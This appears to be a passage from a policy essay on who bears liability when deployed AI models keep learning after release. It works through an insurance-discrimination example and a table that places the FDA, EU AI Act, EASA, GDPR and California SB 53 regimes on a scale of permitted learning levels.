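In Wilf-Townsend's example of the liability problem, a developer builds a model and takes effective steps to stop it from discriminating by race. A software company then adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent uses the product for months and, without meaning to, teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it, and the developer, who has the expertise, didn't control what happened. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be liable.

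The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't escape liability just because the defect appeared later, if the cause was still under its control, as a software update might be. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others can be liable in the manufacturer's place.

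The directive would help someone injured by a badly trained heating controller. It wouldn't help the insurance clients, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. They would have to bring a claim under discrimination law, probably against the insurer, which could then try to recover the money under its contract with the software company.

In this example, I think the software company should bear most of the cost. It knew the insurance business, chose to let ordinary use change the model, and could have tested each change for discrimination before release. The answer would be different if the agent had switched off a safeguard. To tell these cases apart, a court would need to know which version made each decision and what that version had learned from. A company without a version register may therefore find it hard to defend itself.

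### The permission levels each regime leaves open

None of these laws uses the six permission levels, so the placements below are an interpretation and not legal categories.

| Regime | Highest level it seems to leave open | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, no plan | 2 | A new application for each significant change |
| FDA, authorised plan | 3, and perhaps a narrow form of 4 | Specific changes that the provider can test |
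| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 4 | The provider documents the changes in the original assessment |
| EASA's published guidance | 2 | Approval of each new version as a design change |
| Nuclear plants, models with a safety role | 2 in practice | The plant evaluates each change under national rules |
| EU Data Act and GDPR | No fixed limit | A contract for machine data, a legal ground and compatible purpose for personal data |
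| California's SB 53 | No fixed limit | A public report after a substantial modification |

Level 5 does not fit the FDA's change control plans or the AI Act's exemption for planned changes, because nobody can describe in advance what unrestricted learning will change. SB 53 does not forbid Level 5, even though the models the law covers are among the hardest to test.

More than one row can apply to the same system. A hospital in the EU might use a device whose documentation permits level 4, while data protection law prohibits the device from learning from some patients' scans. The device has to operate at level 0 for those scans.
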